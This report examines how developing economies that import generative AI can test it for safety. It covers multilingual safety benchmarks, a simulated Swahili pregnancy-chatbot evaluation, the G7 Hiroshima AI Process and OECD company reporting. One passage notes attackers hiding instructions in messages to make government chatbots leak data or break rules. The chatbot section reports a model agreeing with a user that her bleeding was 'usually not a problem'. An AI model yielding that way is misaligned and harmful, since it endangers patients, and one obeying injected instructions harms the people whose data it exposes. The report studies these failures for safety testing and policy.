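# International cooperation and capacity building for generative AI safety in developing economies

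## What countries that import generative AI need in order to use it safely

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code on request. Developers first train a model to pick up patterns from enormous amounts of text and other material. They then train it further on chosen examples and people's ratings to make its answers more useful and less harmful, and build it into a product with a chat window, content filters and links to other software. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, which few organisations can afford. Companies in the United States and China make most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few developers in countries such as France, Canada and South Korea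 follow.

Nearly every country that doesn't build its own generative AI imports it. Many of these importers are developing economies, the usual short form for the International Monetary Fund's group of emerging market and developing economies. The group includes Kenya, Nepal, India and Brazil, as well as China, which builds frontier models itself.

An imported model usually runs on servers that the developer controls, and people reach it over the internet, so the developer can change or withdraw it at any time. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so a ministry or university can keep its own copy. However, Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a hosted model.

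AI use is still low in many of the countries that import it. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Low use protects people only partly, since a fraudster abroad can send an AI-written message to someone who has never used a chatbot.

### Risks that arrive with the model

The most direct risk is a false or harmful answer in a language the developer barely tested. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three WhatsApp health chatbots in India, South Africa and Kenya by having a language model play the patients. The Indian service screens people for a lung-rehabilitation programme. When it ran on MedGemma, Google's open-weight model for medicine, it routed every English conversation correctly. But in Hindi, and in the mixture of Hindi and English that many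 users type, it repeatedly missed short qualifiers, such as "only for a week", that decided whether a patient was eligible.

Criminals can use generative AI to defraud people even in countries where nobody has bought it. They use it to write scam messages and to make deepfakes, which are synthetic recordings of real people saying or doing things they never did. Bengio and colleagues consider such harms well documented but find little systematic data on how common or severe they are. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes how Kenya's AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests AI models and studies their risks, ran AI agents through simulated fraud and data-leak tasks in Swahili. Such simulations show how a model behaves, but they don't measure how many people have been harmed.

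Countries that import generative AI face both cyber attacks that use AI and attacks on the AI systems they install. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI, according to Bengio and colleagues, and they can target a hospital's network whether or not the hospital uses AI. If a government installs a chatbot, an attacker can also hide instructions in a message to make the model reveal data or ignore its rules. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports joint tests, which included Kenya's institute, in which at least one of two older open-weight models handled only about half of such attempts in Swahili acceptably.

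The problems of depending on a foreign supplier take longer to appear. Kenya's health ministry plans to work with a Barcelona firm, Causal Foundry, on AI that would manage health data and guide clinical decisions, according to iAfrica's *Kenya to Deploy AI in Community Health System to Support Frontline Workers*. Kenya's more than 100,000 community health promoters would be among the main users. If such a supplier raises its price, retires a model or loses permission to export it, a health service built around the product has no quick replacement.

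### How much worse safeguards work outside English

Developers do most of their safety training in English. Several groups have measured whether it carries over to languages with little digital text, which researchers call low-resource or less-resourced languages, and the results differ by model.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots handle safe and unsafe requests about local situations in ten African languages, including Swahili. The requests were drafted with a language model, machine-translated, and then checked and labelled by native speakers. Another model graded how well each chatbot handled the risk, from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 96.7 in the African languages and 98.8 in English. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B scored 68.5 and 87.5, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old open-weight model from Meta, scored 32.2 and 76.0. The grader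 came from the same GPT-5.6 series as Luna, the top scorer, which may have raised Luna's scores a little but would hardly explain Llama's large drop in the African languages.

Azime and colleagues also found that weak models often failed to help with dangerous requests only because their replies were garbled. A simple count of refusals would record these failures as safe behaviour, but the same models may also give garbled answers to ordinary questions, such as a mother's question about her feverish child.

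*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers one explanation for why models may be less safe in these languages. The researchers measured the internal signal that accompanies a refusal, using harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most pairings of language and model, less than 10% of the English signal remained. The models did seem to register what the prompts were about, so the researchers infer that the models pick up the meaning but don't link it to refusal.

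Models also tend to be less accurate on medical questions in less-resourced languages. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,000 questions translated into eight languages, with the translations reviewed by physicians and other medical experts. Average accuracy on the fixed-answer questions was 15.4 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English. Ten of the models also wrote free answers, and 47.2% of those in Swahili received a low overall score, against 10.3% in English. Half the Swahili answers had problems with medical terms. The five proprietary models lost only 1.9 to 5.5 points in the less-resourced languages, but three models built specially for medicine lost 13.6 to 20.8, so Swahili speakers cannot assume that a medical model will be accurate in their language.

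Some models handle harmful prompts worst in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested harmful prompts in ten languages on 61 configurations of models from five families. In 22 configurations, including every configuration of xAI's Grok and of DeepSeek, the worst failures came in English. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier work predicts. The safety gap between languages therefore seems to depend on the model, and a buyer can measure it only by testing the model on offer.

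### Three kinds of help under one name

Capacity building means giving a country the training, tools, institutions, money or infrastructure it needs to do a task itself. Official texts use the phrase for three different things. The first is help using AI for development, which includes funding for data centres, programming courses, or pilot projects in farming and health. The second is help governing AI, which includes training regulators, drafting laws and setting up agencies. The third is help testing AI for safety, so that people in the country can test a model and judge the result.

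In October 2026, Vietnam's science ministry and the UN held a dialogue in Quang Ninh province that combined staff training, research and deployment, access to computing, data and money, and the ability to write and apply AI laws on a single agenda (Vietnam Investment Review, 2026). The agenda, as reported, did not mention safety testing by name. The vice-minister argued there that governance cannot be separated from capability, which is reasonable, since a regulator with no engineers can do little. But a programme with this kind of agenda can train thousands of people and still leave nobody able to tell whether a health chatbot gives dangerous advice in the local language.

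Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) give a more exact list in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, an opinion article published by Tech Policy Press in June. They say a country must train regulators, judges, parliamentarians, auditors, procurement officials, incident responders, researchers and civil society groups. The tools they list include policy observatories, testing tools, audit pipelines, systems for mapping harms and evaluations in specific languages. Nearly everything on the list concerns governance and testing. The article is advocacy and does not estimate costs, but its list is concrete enough to check a programme against.

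### Six tasks, and one Swahili chatbot

A government that imports AI has six tasks: writing rules, reading developers' documentation, testing models locally, buying and deploying systems, handling incidents, and taking part in international rule-making. Suppose a health ministry in East Africa must decide whether to adopt a foreign chatbot that gives medical advice in Swahili. Kenya's health ministry announced a similar plan in September 2025, for AI chatbots that would give citizens round-the-clock access to services, according to Capital FM's *Govt to roll out AI Chatbots to boost access to healthcare* (2025). Based on the list from Bąk and colleagues, the ministry in this example would need roughly the following.

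| Task | Staff | Tools | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | Health regulators, lawyers, parliamentarians | Risk classes for health software | Clinical guidelines, privacy law | The supplier's statement of intended use |
| Reading documentation | An engineer and a clinician working together | A standard list of questions for suppliers | Test results broken down by language | Full safety documents, in confidence if necessary |
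| Testing locally | Swahili-speaking clinicians, researchers | Simulated patients, a scoring guide | Real patient questions without names | The exact version on sale, with its system logs |
| Buying and deploying | Procurement officials, auditors, IT staff | A limited trial, model contract clauses | Costs, nurses' workload | Notice of changes, the right to take data elsewhere |
| Handling incidents | Nurses on call, incident responders, judges | An urgent queue, an off switch, a register | Conversation logs, hospital records | A named contact at the supplier |
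| International rule-making | Diplomats whom the testers brief | Common formats for reports | Local test results and incidents | A seat, and the money to fill it |

Under the first task, the ministry has to decide what kind of service the chatbot provides. Explaining which foods contain iron is health education. If the chatbot also tells a pregnant woman whether her bleeding can wait, it is sorting patients by urgency and should be regulated as a triage service. The ministry can draw on existing guidance to set the standard. Mittal and colleagues studied a Kenyan chatbot that coaches women with diabetes. Local experts based its safety criteria partly on World Health Organization guidance, and required it to keep giving emergency advice even when a user plays down her symptoms.

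The supplier's documents will probably contain little about Swahili. Bengio and colleagues describe patchy disclosure across the industry about training data, evaluations and safety, and accept that trade secrets are part of the reason. The ministry's reader should look for Swahili results on medical questions from the version of the model on sale. English results are a poor substitute. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark of safety filters for African languages, every family of filter scored highest in English, and that performance did not carry over to less-resourced languages.

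The ministry therefore has to test the chatbot. It can use the method of Mittal and colleagues, which needs only the chatbot's WhatsApp number and no technical link to the supplier's system. A simulated patient, whom local experts have modelled on real users, reveals symptoms gradually over up to ten messages. In one run, a user 18 weeks pregnant reported bleeding, and the Kenyan chatbot correctly treated it as urgent. When she then suggested that sex had caused the bleeding and that it had stopped, the chatbot answered that light spotting was "usually not a problem". At first the chatbot kept to its emergency advice in 2 of 9 such scenarios. After four rounds of changes it did so in all of them, on both ChatGPT and MedGemma. Mittal and Mundhra work for UserTrace, which sells this kind of testing, and the set of scenarios changed between rounds. The improvement is therefore less clear-cut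 than these figures suggest, but there is less reason to doubt the original failure.

Some of the faults were outside the model. The software around it closed a conversation whenever a user sent a polite "sawa" (Swahili for "okay"), even if an emergency was unresolved. A tester who sees only the text cannot tell that fault from bad medical judgement by the model, which is the reason to insist on system logs.

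Local staff matter most for language. When Ada Health launched a Swahili symptom checker, allAfrica reported in *Tanzania* that many medical terms had no direct Swahili translation and that health workers made up their own ways of explaining them. Machine-translated test questions can also mislead. When the *HealMed* team replaced them with versions that experts had corrected, Swahili accuracy changed by 3.8 points on average, rising on some datasets and falling on others. Checking by hand takes many people. In Nepal, Sharma, Khadka and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries*, gathered over 14,000 questions from some 9,000 users, and health experts judged 35.1% of the answers proper. The model was GPT-3.5, tested up to February 2024, so the score has little bearing on current systems, but the labour involved is a fair guide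 to what a ministry would face. Shortages of computing power and money are also limits, and they affect far more than health chatbots.

Before a country considers whether an imported AI system is safe, it needs to know whether the system helps anyone. *AI chatbots can boost public health in Africa* (Bizcommunity) describes a review of 54 studies of language AI in African public health, which found measurable improvements in two. The health ministry also has to staff the service. PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women in Kenya, receives 15,000 questions a day in English, Swahili and the Nairobi slang Sheng. Its software flags about 7% of messages as possibly urgent and sends them to nurses, or roughly 1,000 messages a day (WXXI News, 2026, *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?*).

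An open-weight model best protects the ministry if a supplier withdraws, but in the tests by Azime and colleagues and in *HealMed*, the performance of open-weight models dropped the most outside English. A small filter is a cheap partial remedy. Azime and colleagues trained one for African languages that competed with models up to 30 times its size, and a local university could plausibly run one. If the ministry instead chooses a model that runs on the supplier's servers, its contract should require the supplier to warn it of every change, because test results hold only for the version tested.

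Mittal and colleagues point out that user ratings reward some mistakes, since a woman who has talked a chatbot into agreeing that her symptoms are harmless goes away satisfied. The ministry would have to compare conversation logs with hospital admissions to find such cases. It also needs a person to respond when a conversation raises a concern. In one simulation, the Kenyan system passed a concern to a clinician and closed the session, so the user's next message, about voices telling her to harm her baby, went to an automatic menu. The developers changed the system so that a human operator takes over the conversation.

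The ministry's findings are useful in other countries too, since Swahili speakers in Tanzania, Uganda and eastern Congo may use the same model. Bąk and colleagues argue more generally that a regulator who cannot evaluate a frontier model leaves "a detection, response and remedy problem for everyone". Sharing the findings is part of international rule-making, and three bodies do much of the rule-making for AI.

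The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal group of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, none of which is a developing economy. The European Union also takes part. The G7 has no founding treaty and cannot bind even its own members, so its declarations are political promises.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a treaty body of about forty mostly rich countries that compares policies and drafts standards. Its council can adopt decisions that bind members, but it issued its AI Principles as a recommendation, which carries no legal force.

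Each of the 193 member states of the United Nations (UN) has one vote in the General Assembly, whose resolutions on AI are recommendations. Only the Security Council can order all members to act, and only on matters of peace and security. Any of its five permanent members can veto such an order.

A health ministry that wants a developer's Swahili test results must get them through its country's laws or its contract with the developer, or rely on what developers choose to publish.

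## The Hiroshima AI Process and its Friends Group

The Hiroshima AI Process began in May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and told their ministers to work on common rules for generative AI. Japan led the process because it held the G7's rotating presidency that year.

### Five months of drafting

The ministers issued an interim statement on 7 September 2023. In October Japan presented the work in Kyoto while hosting the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly meeting on internet policy open to governments, companies and civil society. *ICT国際戦略の推進* (2026), a chapter of the annual white paper from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes the session. Prime Minister Kishida Fumio promised rules that would let the whole world, including the Global South, benefit from safe generative AI. The communications minister described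 progress on the texts for developers and said Japan would keep listening. Panellists from inside and outside the G7 voiced support, and the ministry mentions no changes they asked for.

On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders announced two finished texts for organisations that develop advanced AI, the International Guiding Principles and the International Code of Conduct. In their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), they called on developers to commit to the Code and promised to review both texts "as necessary". They also told ministers to consult governments beyond the G7, including those of developing and emerging economies. Apart from outreach such as the Kyoto session, this instruction to consult developing countries came when the texts were already finished.

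The ministers completed a wider package, the Comprehensive Policy Framework, on 1 December, and the leaders endorsed it five days later. It consists of an OECD report on the opportunities and risks of generative AI, the Guiding Principles, the Code of Conduct, and cooperation on joint projects. By then the Guiding Principles had two versions, one for developers and one for "all AI actors". The second version covers, for example, a health ministry that installs a chatbot, while the Code covers only the company that built the model.

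### What the eleven actions offer an importing country

*Hiroshima AI Process*, a reference page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US non-profit, summarizes the Code's eleven voluntary actions. Developers should identify risks, watch for vulnerabilities after release, report publicly, share information, and adopt policies for governance and risk management. They should also apply security controls, mark the origin of AI-generated content, do safety research, apply AI to global challenges, work on technical standards, and protect the data that goes into their systems.

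Public reporting probably matters most to a country that imports AI, because a ministry can read the reports before it buys a system. But none of the eleven actions, as CAIDP summarises them, concerns the languages in which a developer tests a model, so a company could report in good faith without covering a language such as Swahili.

Under two other actions, developers would watch their systems after release and share what they find, so a fault that shows up in Kenya could be fixed before it harms patients in Tanzania. That works only if the information reaches the governments and hospitals using the system, as well as other developers. Marking the origin of content would help people recognise deepfakes if someone in the country has the tools to check for the marks. Data safeguards matter for any service that handles health records. Importers benefit only indirectly from security controls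 and safety research.

Developers carry out the Code's actions, so by supporting the Code, the government of Laos endorses conduct it hopes to see from companies abroad. CAIDP's leaders welcomed the process in a statement to the G7 in June 2025, but warned that "voluntary commitments will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights" and urged the G7 to write the principles into law. An importing country could also pass its own law making publication of safety results a condition of sale, though a country with a small market has less power to insist on this than the G7 members do.

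### What joining commits a country to

Kishida announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group on 2 May 2024 at an OECD ministerial meeting in Paris. It had 49 founding members, including the European Union. CFISS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* described them as mainly OECD countries. The group is separate from the UN's Group of Friends on AI capacity building, in which China is a leading member.

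Any country or region that supports the "spirit" of the process can join, according to Japan's announcements, which mention no admission test, fee or vote. Kishida said that members would work with Japan to implement the Principles and the Code, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. This is a political promise, and each country decides how to keep it. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*, called the framework a voluntary set of principles.

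Members meet online regularly and in person about once a year. Iida Yoichi, the Japanese official who chairs the group, also chairs the OECD's committee on digital policy, according to the slides *AIを含むデジタル分野のガバナンス議論の状況* (飯田 [Iida], 2025). This makes it easier to coordinate the two bodies and places both under a chair from a G7 country.

Friends Group members can comment on the texts, but the published rules do not give members the power to amend them. In 2023, the G7 leaders promised to review the texts through "ongoing inclusive multistakeholder consultations", which leaves decisions about changes with the G7. CAIDP's list of official documents up to December 2025 includes no second edition of the Code. The G7 and the OECD have revised only the Reporting Framework, the questionnaire in which developers describe how they apply the Code.

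Japan added a second body, the Partners' Community, at the group's first in-person meeting in February 2025. The communications ministry's *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* lists 16 founding partners, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the World Bank and the Japan International Cooperation Agency (JICA), which runs much of Japan's foreign aid. Partners are meant to help governments understand and apply the process, and to encourage more developers to report. Membership is free and carries no obligations, according to the ministry's briefing *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025). Officials from small countries gain direct contact with companies that rarely have an office in their capital, but governments also learn about the Code partly from the companies it is supposed to guide.

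By October 2025 there were 26 partners, and every company among them was American or Japanese. Infosys, an Indian software company, had joined by February 2026, and the total reached 38 in March.

### From 49 members to 66

According to the communications ministry's *News & Updates*, the early additions to the group were Kenya on 14 May 2024, Nigeria and Brunei on 30 May, Israel on 9 June, Cambodia on 6 September and Viet Nam on 2 December. Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications (2026) dates the country's accession to May 2024, perhaps counting from when Cambodia agreed to join.

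Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt followed in 2025. The Philippines, Senegal and Peru had joined by 16 February 2026, when the ministry reported 62 members in *広島AIプロセス等の国際・国内動向報告* (2026). The group had 66 members a month later.

It's possible to sort most of the members by income. The ministry listed 57 countries and the EU in its *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025). Adding the Philippines, Senegal, Peru and Switzerland, which took part in the March 2026 meeting as a member, gives 61 countries, or all but four of the current membership. By the World Bank's income groups of July 2025, they divide as follows:

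| Income group | Countries | Members outside the high-income group |
|---|---|---|
| High | 43 | |
| Upper-middle | 9 | Argentina, Colombia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Serbia, Thailand, Türkiye |
| Lower-middle | 9 | Cambodia, Egypt, India, Kenya, Laos, Nigeria, the Philippines, Senegal, Viet Nam |
| Low | 0 | |

The IMF's group of emerging market and developing economies is wider than the two middle rows, since it also includes high-income countries such as Chile, Poland and the United Arab Emirates. Even so, the Friends Group has shifted toward middle-income countries, which by the table's income classification made up eight of the 48 founding countries and ten of the 13 counted as joining later. Japan has therefore extended the Friends Group beyond the OECD, but not yet to the poorest countries.

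The Friends Group's list of 61 members does not include China, Brazil, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Ethiopia, South Africa or Russia. Brazil attended the March 2026 meeting as an observer. One or two of the others could be among the four members not on the list, but China runs its own programme. Four African countries are listed, and Kenya is the only one of them with Swahili as a national language. Tanzania, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo are not listed, although their health services could reuse a Kenyan test of a Swahili chatbot.

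### Who came to Tokyo in March 2026

The second in-person meeting took place in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026. Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae had announced it as a ministerial meeting on the use of AI, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March* (2026). The communications ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) reports 190 participants from 35 countries and regions.

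That figure includes company staff, academics and Brazil's observers. Only 34 of the 66 members attended, including Japan, along with 32 of the 38 partners. Nine countries sent ministerial-level representatives, five of them developing economies (Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Peru).

About 40 members attended the first meeting in February 2025, when the group had 55, so attendance fell while membership grew. The drop could be due to timing and limited staff, since India had held a large AI summit only a month before the later meeting and a small ministry can't send people to everything. But it suggests that for a fair number of members, joining has meant little more than being on the list.

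Japan's foreign ministry also invited AI officials from Brazil, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam to Tokyo for the week of the Friends Group meeting, and they attended its first day. They spent the rest of the week mostly on company visits and four sessions in which start-ups pitched their products, according to the ministry's *Visit Program to Japan for AI Policy Officials from the Global South* (2026). They met staff of Japan's AI Safety Institute at a lunch that three other institutions also attended.

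### The Action Plan 2026, project by project

The meeting ended with an action plan for the following year, which groups projects under two headings, AI governance and the "social deployment" of AI (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). The table covers the 20 entries in the plan's annex and the World Bank's academy, which appears only in the main text. In the table, "safety" means work on risks, security or deceptive content, "governance" means rules and documentation, and "adoption" means skills, infrastructure and use.

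| Leader | Project | Mainly concerns | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank and Japan's communications ministry | AI Academy courses for members | Adoption | Announced in March 2026 |
| JICA | Online AI course for the Global South; research links with local industry | Adoption | Ran in 2025, to grow in 2026 |
| UN Development Programme | Advice on strategy for over 20 countries; work on African infrastructure | Adoption, some governance | 2026 |
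| Asian Productivity Organization | Podcasts, panels, a summit, student internships | Adoption | Summit in October or November 2026 |
| Centres linked to the Global Partnership on AI | Student communities in the Global South | Adoption | No date |
| Business Software Alliance | Policy advice on adoption by companies | Adoption | Already launched |
| Singapore's media and technology regulator | Workshop on chatbot safety; session on AI agents; comparison of the Code with ASEAN's guide | Safety and governance | No date |
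| Thailand's foreign ministry | Workshop on the OECD's policy toolkit | Governance | No date |
| CAIDP | Web page, webinar and newsletter items on the process | Governance | Page online |
| ISACA, a professional association | Round table on training and certificates | Governance | No date |
| Fayston Preparatory School, South Korea | Paper comparing the Reporting Framework with school governance | Governance | 2026 |
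| NTT | Sharing how it governs AI in nearly 1,000 group companies | Governance | No date |
| Anthropic | Publishing model documentation, safety results and usage data | Governance and safety | Already running |
| Google | Model documentation; AI for social problems | Governance and adoption | Already running |
| Microsoft | Sharing governance practices; skills courses | Governance and adoption | Already running |
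| Autodesk | Cards describing its AI features; free software for students | Governance and adoption | Already running |
| Salesforce | Report on trusted AI; free courses | Governance and adoption | Partly running |
| SaferAI, a European non-profit | Workshop on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI | Safety | First half of 2026 |
| Adobe | Seminar on marking the origin of content | Safety | Second half of 2026 |
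| Fujitsu | Sharing research on risk assessment and secure design | Safety | No date |
| KDDI | Website on AI security | Safety | Already running |

Seven of the 21 entries, all from companies or their trade association, largely describe work the organisation was already doing. A Korean preparatory school's paper on school governance gets as much space as most other entries. Among governments in developing economies, only Thailand's and Egypt's lead an activity. The plan names Egypt's communications ministry as a co-leader of seminars and round tables on governance and transparency, but gives no details of what the ministry will do.

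The World Bank's academy is probably the most useful item for a country that imports AI. It will offer members courses in Japan on skills, infrastructure, "small AI" (broadly, simple and affordable tools that need little computing power), and multilingual and localised applications. The obvious audience is Friends Group members from poorer countries, and the World Bank described the academy at the meeting as support for capacity building in the Global South. The courses are about building and running AI, but some of the same work is needed to test it. A team that builds a health application in Khmer has to collect real questions in Khmer and see where the model fails, and these are also the first steps in testing a chatbot that a ministry wants to buy.

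Besides expanding its online course, Japan's aid agency JICA plans to link AI researchers with local industry through universities and institutes it has supported in the past. This is a sensible way to keep skills in a country, because these institutions are more likely to still exist in five years than a project office set up for the purpose. The entry gives no number of places or countries and doesn't mention safety.

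The safety entries are mostly lectures, websites or seminars. SaferAI's workshop was for academics working on risks to society as a whole. Singapore's workshop on making chatbots' performance and safety more transparent comes closest to what the East African health ministry needs. NTT offers to share its methods for assessing safety. Nobody commits to training a government's staff to test a model in their own language.

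The group set no common budget and no date for reporting results, so progress since March is hard to judge. CAIDP has put its promised page on the process online, with figures updated to May 2026. Bilateral work also continues. Japan and the Philippines signed a statement on AI cooperation on 28 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Japan and Philippines signed joint statement of intent*, 2026). That statement is outside the group's plan, although the Philippines had joined the group only a few months before. Adobe's seminar and the Asian Productivity Organization's summit could still take place on schedule later this year.

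### What the G7 ministers said in May 2026

The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026 under France's presidency. In their declaration (G7, 2026), they welcomed the Friends Group's work, "the further expansion of its membership from developing countries", and the Action Plan. They also praised the revised Reporting Framework. They offered the group no money and no part in revising the Code.

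Poorer countries come up in two other places, both about using AI. The ministers mentioned the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, a G7 programme that works with African countries, and a cancer-detection project aimed especially at low- and middle-income countries. They also planned talks on making different methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare. They named the OECD and an international network for AI measurement and evaluation as participants, along with "various stakeholders". Friends Group members could presumably count as stakeholders, but the ministers didn't name them.

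Brazil, India and Kenya attended the meeting as invited countries, together with South Korea and Switzerland. Japan's representative, Horiuchi Noriko, argued there for extending the Friends Group further among developing countries, according to the communications ministry's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). The G7 ministers issued the declaration in their own name and thanked partner countries for their "valuable insights".

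### Can a group build trust around rules it did not write?

Supporters of the process argue that the meetings themselves are worth having. Takemi's conference paper *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue* traces the steps from the OECD's early report on generative AI to the three-hour breakout sessions in Tokyo. She concludes that Japan and its partners "cultivated rather than declared" the basis for cooperation. She argues that repeated meetings, questionnaires and consultations gave participants a shared vocabulary, and that the Principles and the Code can change as the technology does. The World Economic Forum (2025) adds that countries still building their institutions can align with shared principles before they are ready to regulate.

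Neither source is neutral, because Takemi advises Japan's government and the World Economic Forum belongs to the Partners' Community. But the idea is plausible. An official in Phnom Penh who has met the chatbot team at Singapore's regulator has someone to call when a product goes wrong, even if the official didn't help draft the Code.

The objection is that the G7 finished the Code in October 2023, before the Friends Group began in May 2024, so everyone outside the G7 joined by endorsing a text that already existed. Membership figures can't show whether this has damaged trust. Ten middle-income countries have joined since the launch, which shows that they don't find the text offensive. But joining is free and carries no duties, so it is weak evidence that they trust the people who wrote it. Attendance fell, and this is slightly better evidence because attending takes time and money.

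Countries that import AI did not help draft the Code, and its detail probably suffered as a result. The eleven actions place almost no burden on these countries, and few governments would object to companies identifying risks. But a drafter from an importing country could have asked for test results by language, or for a duty to warn foreign governments when a deployed model turns out to be faulty. Both would have made the Code more useful to the health ministry, and neither is among the eleven actions in CAIDP's summary. The G7 could still add them if it reviews the text, as its leaders promised.

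Takemi notes that feedback from the questionnaire's pilot and from stakeholders shaped the 2026 version, which is easier for smaller companies to fill in. Most of the people with revisions to suggest were developers, though. Twenty organisations in ten countries took part in the pilot in 2024, according to CAIDP. A January 2026 paper on the questionnaire recommends opening it to more Friends Group countries, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP.

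At the close of the Tokyo meeting, Parliamentary Vice-Minister Shimada Tomoaki said that Japan intends to "co-create" AI ecosystems suited to each country, including those in the Global South (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs SHIMADA's attendance at the closing ceremony* (2026)). The ministry's overview *AI Diplomacy* applies the same word to governance, lists AI partnerships with India, Southeast Asia, Central Asia and Africa, and includes the global expansion of Japan's own AI business among its aims.

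This answers part of the objection. A country can shape what it builds with Japanese help, and Japan's programmes differ by region. But the ministry describes implementation of the Code as spreading to the Global South, which leaves other countries applying the Code rather than writing it. The comparison with ASEAN's guide and the Action Plan's study of how the Hiroshima texts fit with national frameworks are more promising, because both start from members' own rules. If members found a gap in the Code through that work and the G7 changed the text to close it, Japan would have a much better answer to the objection.

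## Company safety reports and their use in Southeast Asia

Governments in Southeast Asia can't make a developer in California follow the Code of Conduct, but they can read what it publishes through the Reporting Framework. In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento, Italy, asked the OECD for a way to monitor how companies apply the Code. The OECD piloted the framework's questionnaire with 20 organisations from 19 July to 6 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. It opened the finished version on 7 February 2025.

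### From questionnaire to published report

As of January 2026, OECD rules allowed reports only from organisations based in an OECD member country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group linked to the OECD), or a country that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. Membership of the Friends Group doesn't make a country's organisations eligible, so a government can support the Hiroshima process even if its own companies cannot file reports.

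An eligible organisation reporting under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) framework must answer every question and attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by two US policy organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology. Most questions require a description. In one, the company explains how it tests a model before moving it beyond development, for example by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Another is a yes-or-no question about whether the company uses incident reports to identify risks. For the trial of version 2.0, the OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimated that answering the questions would take about three to four hours.

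OECD staff then check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links open. According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they do not assess whether the answers are true. The OECD publishes the answers in full on its website, next to the organisation's name and logo, and warns that publication is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code.

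The OECD can remove a company that stops reporting for more than a year, ignores a request for more information, or turns out to have given inaccurate answers. Nobody at the OECD checks the answers, so evidence of an inaccurate one would have to come from outside, perhaps from a journalist or a regulator that has tested the product. The published rules include no procedure for submitting such a complaint. The yearly reporting rule also seems to be loosely enforced. In early October 2026, the OECD's site still listed six organisations whose only report dated from the first half of 2025.

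### What version 2.0 changed

In December 2025, G7 ministers asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand, according to CAIDP. After a trial with organisations from seven countries, the OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, the day before the G7's digital ministers met in Paris.

The main change in the new form, according to the OECD (2026), is that each organisation now concentrates on the questions that suit its role as a model developer, application developer or deployer (an organisation that puts an AI system to use). The form also covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and has a simpler layout for small firms. Companies can refer to testing tools in the OECD's online catalogue instead of describing them from scratch. Microsoft, which files reports itself, says it contributed to the OECD-led task force that developed the new version,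 according to IT Brief Australia.

Separating the roles of model developer and product builder could help countries that import AI. Some of the faults in the Kenyan pregnancy chatbot were in the software around the model, and the model's developer would know nothing about them. A report from the company that built the chatbot might cover them. Ubie, a Japanese company that makes a symptom checker, is among the organisations that filed a report in 2026.

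### How many companies have reported

The OECD published 19 reports in the first round in spring 2025. The total reached 25 by the end of that year and was still 25 on 4 May 2026, according to CAIDP.

Tunisie Focus, citing *Le Monde*, reported a much larger figure for the G7 meeting at the end of May, which it said had brought 56 new companies into the Hiroshima process, including Google, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Amazon. The OECD wrote that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete a report using version 2.0, and its list of names is consistent with 56. But at least 15 of them, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, had already reported in 2025, so only about 40 were new. The organisations had also promised only to fill in the questionnaire. The G7 ministers gave no number in their declaration, and referred to "significantly broader private sector engagement".

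About 20 of the 56 organisations that had pledged to publish reports had done so by early October. The OECD's list gives 2 October 2026 as the publication date for 31 reports, including some from organisations that were not on the list of pledges. Mistral AI, Capgemini and Zalando had pledged but were not yet on the OECD's list, although the OECD had asked companies to submit reports by 1 September if they wanted to be included in its next analysis.

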